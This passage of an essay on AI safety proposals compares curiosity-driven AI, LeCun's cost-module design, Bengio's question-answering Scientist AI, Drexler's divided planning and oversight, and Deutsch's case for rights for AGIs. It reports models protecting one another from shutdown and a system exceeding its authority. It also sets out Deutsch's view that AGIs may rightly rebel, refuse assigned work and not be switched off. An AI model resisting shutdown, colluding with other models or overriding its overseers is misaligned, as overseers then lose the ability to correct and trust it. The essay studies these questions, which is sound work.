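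These objections are strongest against a machine that values only discovery. Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for making the AI safe. An AI built to find cures could value discovery a little and patients' lives much more. Even then, valuing discovery might distract it from finding cures. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a pill that makes people love opening car doors, which could make them worse at buying groceries.

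Alexander also doubts that anyone could train a maximally curious machine. Suppose xAI rewarded a machine whenever it seemed curious, and it searched for lost cities in Guatemala and probed the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. If it became powerful enough, the easiest way to do that would be to empty the solar system. Or it might have learned to value complexity by a formal measure that ranks random noise above people.

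The second danger is the noisy-TV problem on a larger scale. Viteri and colleagues' work offers a partial answer, because rewarding an agent for information about which world it is in does not favour noise, though it does not favour people either.

So far there is little direct evidence about Musk's plan. In 2025, xAI told its model Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, says this happened because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. The episode does show that a short instruction can have effects its writers did not want. But an instruction about political speech is very different from a reward for discovery, so Grok's behavior is weak evidence about what a curious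 machine would do.

Alexander's most practical argument is that the owners of the cure system should first build it to follow orders, because they can then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if that goes badly. If they build it to be curious above all, they can't later count on it to follow orders or to keep working on the disease.

### Fixed drives and a changing task

The computer scientist Yann LeCun would also build in drives, but keep them separate from the task. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine made of several modules, a design that LeCun (2023) summarised in a talk on "objective-driven AI". A perception module estimates the present state of the world, and an actor proposes a series of actions. A world model predicts the states those actions would lead to, and a cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls discomfort.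 The actor searches for the actions with the least total discomfort. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the cost module into two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a broken rule. This part contains the machine's drives, and designers could include a drive to explore. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost from a memory of past states and their intrinsic costs. For example, a robot's intrinsic cost might rise only when its battery is nearly flat. Its critic could learn that the battery usually gets that low when the robot is far from a charger with 20% charge left, so the robot would turn back in time.

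In LeCun's notation, the cost of a state *s* is

*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*<sub>i</sub> IC<sub>i</sub>(*s*) + Σ *v*<sub>j</sub> TC<sub>j</sub>(*s*),

where each IC is a hard-wired cost, each TC is a prediction from the critic, and the configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*. The drives are therefore fixed, but their influence on a decision is not.

Suppose the cure system has a hard-wired penalty of 20 for each patient it injures, and a task penalty of 1 for each percentage point by which its chance of finding a cure falls short of 100%. A bold trial has a 90% chance of finding a cure but would injure two patients, so its total penalty is 10 + 40 = 50. A cautious trial has a 70% chance and would injure nobody, so its penalty is 30, and the system chooses it. But if the configurator triples the weight on the task, the penalty is 30 + 40 = 70 for the bold trial and 90 for the cautious one. The system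 now chooses the bold trial and injures two patients, although its drive against injuring them hasn't changed. To protect patients, the designers would also have to limit the weight on the task.

LeCun argues that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the machine's behaviour might drift. But a mistake in the intrinsic cost would then be permanent too. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes such a mistake in a fable about humans who serve ants. In one version, the humans feel deep satisfaction when they kill an anteater, and they end up farming anteaters and releasing them beside the ants' colonies so that they have more to kill. Similarly, a system built to cure a disease, with a hard-wired discomfort at every positive test, could reduce that discomfort by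 testing fewer people.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes criticises LeCun's intrinsic cost. One difficulty is that a fixed rule has to work on the machine's learned representation of the world. The designers must write a rule that recognises an injured patient in that representation and still works after the machine has learned more and represents patients differently.

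LeCun expects his machines to have the equivalent of emotions. Something like pain would come from the intrinsic cost, and something like fear from the critic's predictions. But such a machine need not want to choose its own goals, and it would care about interference only if interference raised its expected cost.

Researchers have since built parts of the design. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that LeCun's proposal did not specify how to train such a machine. Later systems use a *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts a compact list of numbers describing the next state instead of predicting every pixel. They plan by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to a goal in this representation.

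Two states can look close but be hard to move between, like rooms on either side of a wall. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, therefore trained the representation so that distance reflected how hard it was to get from one state to another. This made planning much better on simple control tasks. Other problems remain. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) finds that how accurately a model predicts the next step is a poor guide to how well it plans, and *CriticJEPA* (2026) argues that world models are better at judging plans than at optimising them.

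These experiments test LeCun's ideas about planning but not about drives, because the systems' objective is mostly to minimise the distance to a goal. LeCun said in 2023 that people would not give agency to systems as hard to control as language models, but, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, companies now use them as agents.

### A scientist that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed leaving out goals altogether. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would give its answers as probabilities and take no actions in the world.

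Medical researchers could ask a Scientist AI how likely a certain protein is to cause a disease, and which compounds would probably block that protein. They would then choose a compound and run the trial themselves. If the system has no goal beyond its answer, it gains nothing from staying on after it has answered, so it has no reason to resist being switched off.

Conitzer uses another version of the fable to show what people would give up. In it, humans are allowed to study the world but can help the ants only by telling them things. They tell the ants where to find food, but when a deadly fungus arrives, they can't explain infectious disease to them, and many ants die. The cure system's owners would be better off than the ants, because people can use a drug without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But an answer would be useless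 if nobody could turn it into a drug or a trial.

Science requires choosing experiments, but a system can help people choose them without pursuing information itself. Suppose two theories of the disease are equally likely. One test comes out positive 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is, so on average it provides 0.53 bits of information about which theory is true. Another test is always positive under the first theory and never under the second, so it provides 1 bit. A system can calculate both numbers and tell people which test is more informative without wanting anyone to run either.

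But the more informative test isn't always more useful. If both theories recommend the same drug, neither test helps anyone choose a treatment. The researchers therefore have to say in their question what the information is for, perhaps by asking which test would most improve their chance of choosing the right drug.

The objection becomes more serious if someone connects the system to a laboratory. Suppose a short program queries the system for the best test, has robots run it, adds the result to the data and repeats the process. The combination now pursues information, even though the question-answering part hasn't changed. Conitzer asks whether people would eventually give in to the temptation to let such a system act, and whether it might try to get more computing power to answer questions better, which would mean it had acquired an unintended goal.

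*ExplorationBench* suggests that an AI scientist could perform worse if it has no say in which experiments are run. In its programming test, systems did far better after choosing their own experiments than after a fixed series. A Scientist AI could avoid most of this loss by recommending each experiment for people to approve. But these systems were language models working as agents, so the result is only indirect evidence about a machine built without goals.

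### Planning, choosing and acting in separate systems

Drexler would allow AI systems to act, but would not give any one of them the whole job. *The Resource Frame* calls this a "Structured Agency Architecture" and bases it on how organisations already handle large projects. Some models write alternative plans and others analyse them. People choose a plan or ask for changes. Other systems then carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources, and another group checks the results.

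AI systems can help search for a cure without wanting patients to recover. One model might propose ten research programmes, and another might point out that two of them rely on a disputed result. The hospital's research board picks one of the other eight. A laboratory system then gets three months, a budget and a list of permitted compounds, and a separate model examines its data. Drexler limits these systems' authority but not their intelligence, and expects a smarter system to be better in every role.

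This arrangement is slow. If the project needs 1,000 experiments and the board takes a day to approve each one, approvals alone take almost three years. If the board approves batches of 50 instead, at a day per batch, approvals take 20 days, but the laboratory system then makes most of the choices within each batch. *ExplorationBench* found that systems learn more when they can respond to their own results, which is a reason to let the system make those choices. People would still decide which disease it works on, what it may spend and when it stops.

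A harder problem is whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this problem when discussing the idea of asking AI systems to work out how to make AI safe. Developers can keep rejecting flawed proposals, but they may end up with one too complicated for them to find its flaws. Suppose a planner writes only flawed plans, and the board has a 90% chance of catching each one. After 20 plans, there is an 88% chance that the board has approved at least one. A second planner would help only if it didn't make the same mistakes.

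Punjwani and Goldblum's experiment, which used separate explorers and a student, is good evidence that dividing the work can help in training. The drive to explore was useful in one part of the process, and the designers didn't have to reward the final model for exploring.

The evidence from systems at work is less encouraging for Drexler's plan. The plan relies on systems staying within the authority people give them, which GPT-6.1 Astra failed to do reliably. It also relies on models reporting honestly on other models. University of California researchers found models protecting one another from shutdown, which gives some reason to worry that a checking model might cover for the laboratory system. Drexler accepts that the structure would reduce risks without removing them, and leaves the detailed designs for other work.

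### Rights for machines that can think

Deutsch doesn't object to any of this for present AI systems. He writes that giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, may be weird but doesn't harm it. He thinks an AGI would be different, because anything that can create explanations is a person. In his view, building an AGI that could not help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child who couldn't choose a path in life. Such AGIs would have a moral right to rebel, and he thinks some eventually would.

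Deutsch proposes giving AGIs full "human" rights and membership of the same culture as people. He argues that fear of punishment isn't the main reason people in open societies keep promises and obey laws, and he sees no reason why machines raised in such a society would differ. Some would still commit crimes, as some people do. Daniel Dennett had objected that punishment can't work on a machine that can copy itself. Deutsch replies that copying is expensive, because a copy needs hardware and a share of the original's possessions, and that a court could fine a machine, reducing its access to resources.

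If the cure system is not a person, its owners can keep it at work. If it is, they have to ask whether it wants the job. It might accept, as a doctor would, or it might prefer to compose music, and they would have no right to switch it off for refusing. Patients might then go without a cure. Deutsch would add that a machine forced to work on one thing deals less well with unforeseen difficulties. The mathematical discoveries AI systems made in 2026 are some evidence against this, although he could say that those systems were not AGIs.

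The owners would need a way to tell whether the system is a person. Deutsch expects people to know an AGI when they see one, but that would not settle a disagreement between the system's owners and its defenders. The quantum gravity test he later accepted might help, but a system could fail it and still deserve rights. By his account, withholding rights from a person would be slavery. But giving property and legal protection to a machine with no moral sense could be dangerous and hard to reverse.

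Conitzer says he is arguing neither for nor against freedom for AI, though his fable seems at first to support Deutsch. In its opening version, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. The humans are content but never develop science. When a disease strikes, they have no theory of infection and go on with their usual tasks while colonies collapse. A reader may feel that the humans should have been free.

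The humans in this version fail because their tasks are too narrow. To save the ants, they would have to study disease, but they would not have to choose their own purpose. Two later versions show that permission to study isn't enough. In one, humans learn about infection in their spare time and identify the fungus, but still do only their old tasks. In another, they may act on what they know, but only in ways that an ant would recognise, so they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't make a drug against the fungus.

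The ant colonies need helpers with a broad goal and the freedom to choose how to reach it, but that freedom also made the anteater farms possible. In the final version, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand everything that humans understand, and its members can't agree. Conitzer finds no version completely satisfactory.

Deutsch would reject the comparison with ants. He argues that any general-purpose computer can run any computation that another can, so human brains can think whatever an AGI can, given enough speed and memory. That condition is demanding, because a single AI chip can perform about a thousand trillion steps in a second, and a person doing one step a second would need some 32 million years to do the same. Deutsch expects technology to give people the same speed and memory as machines, whereas Conitzer assumes that human brains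 stay roughly as they are. If Conitzer is right, equal rights would protect the machines, but people might be unable to enforce their own.

Conitzer acknowledges that methods that fail for such a superintelligence may still work for an AI that surpasses people in only some ways. The cure system could be such an AI. It might predict how molecules bind far better than any chemist, while its owners still understood what a trial was for and when to stop it.
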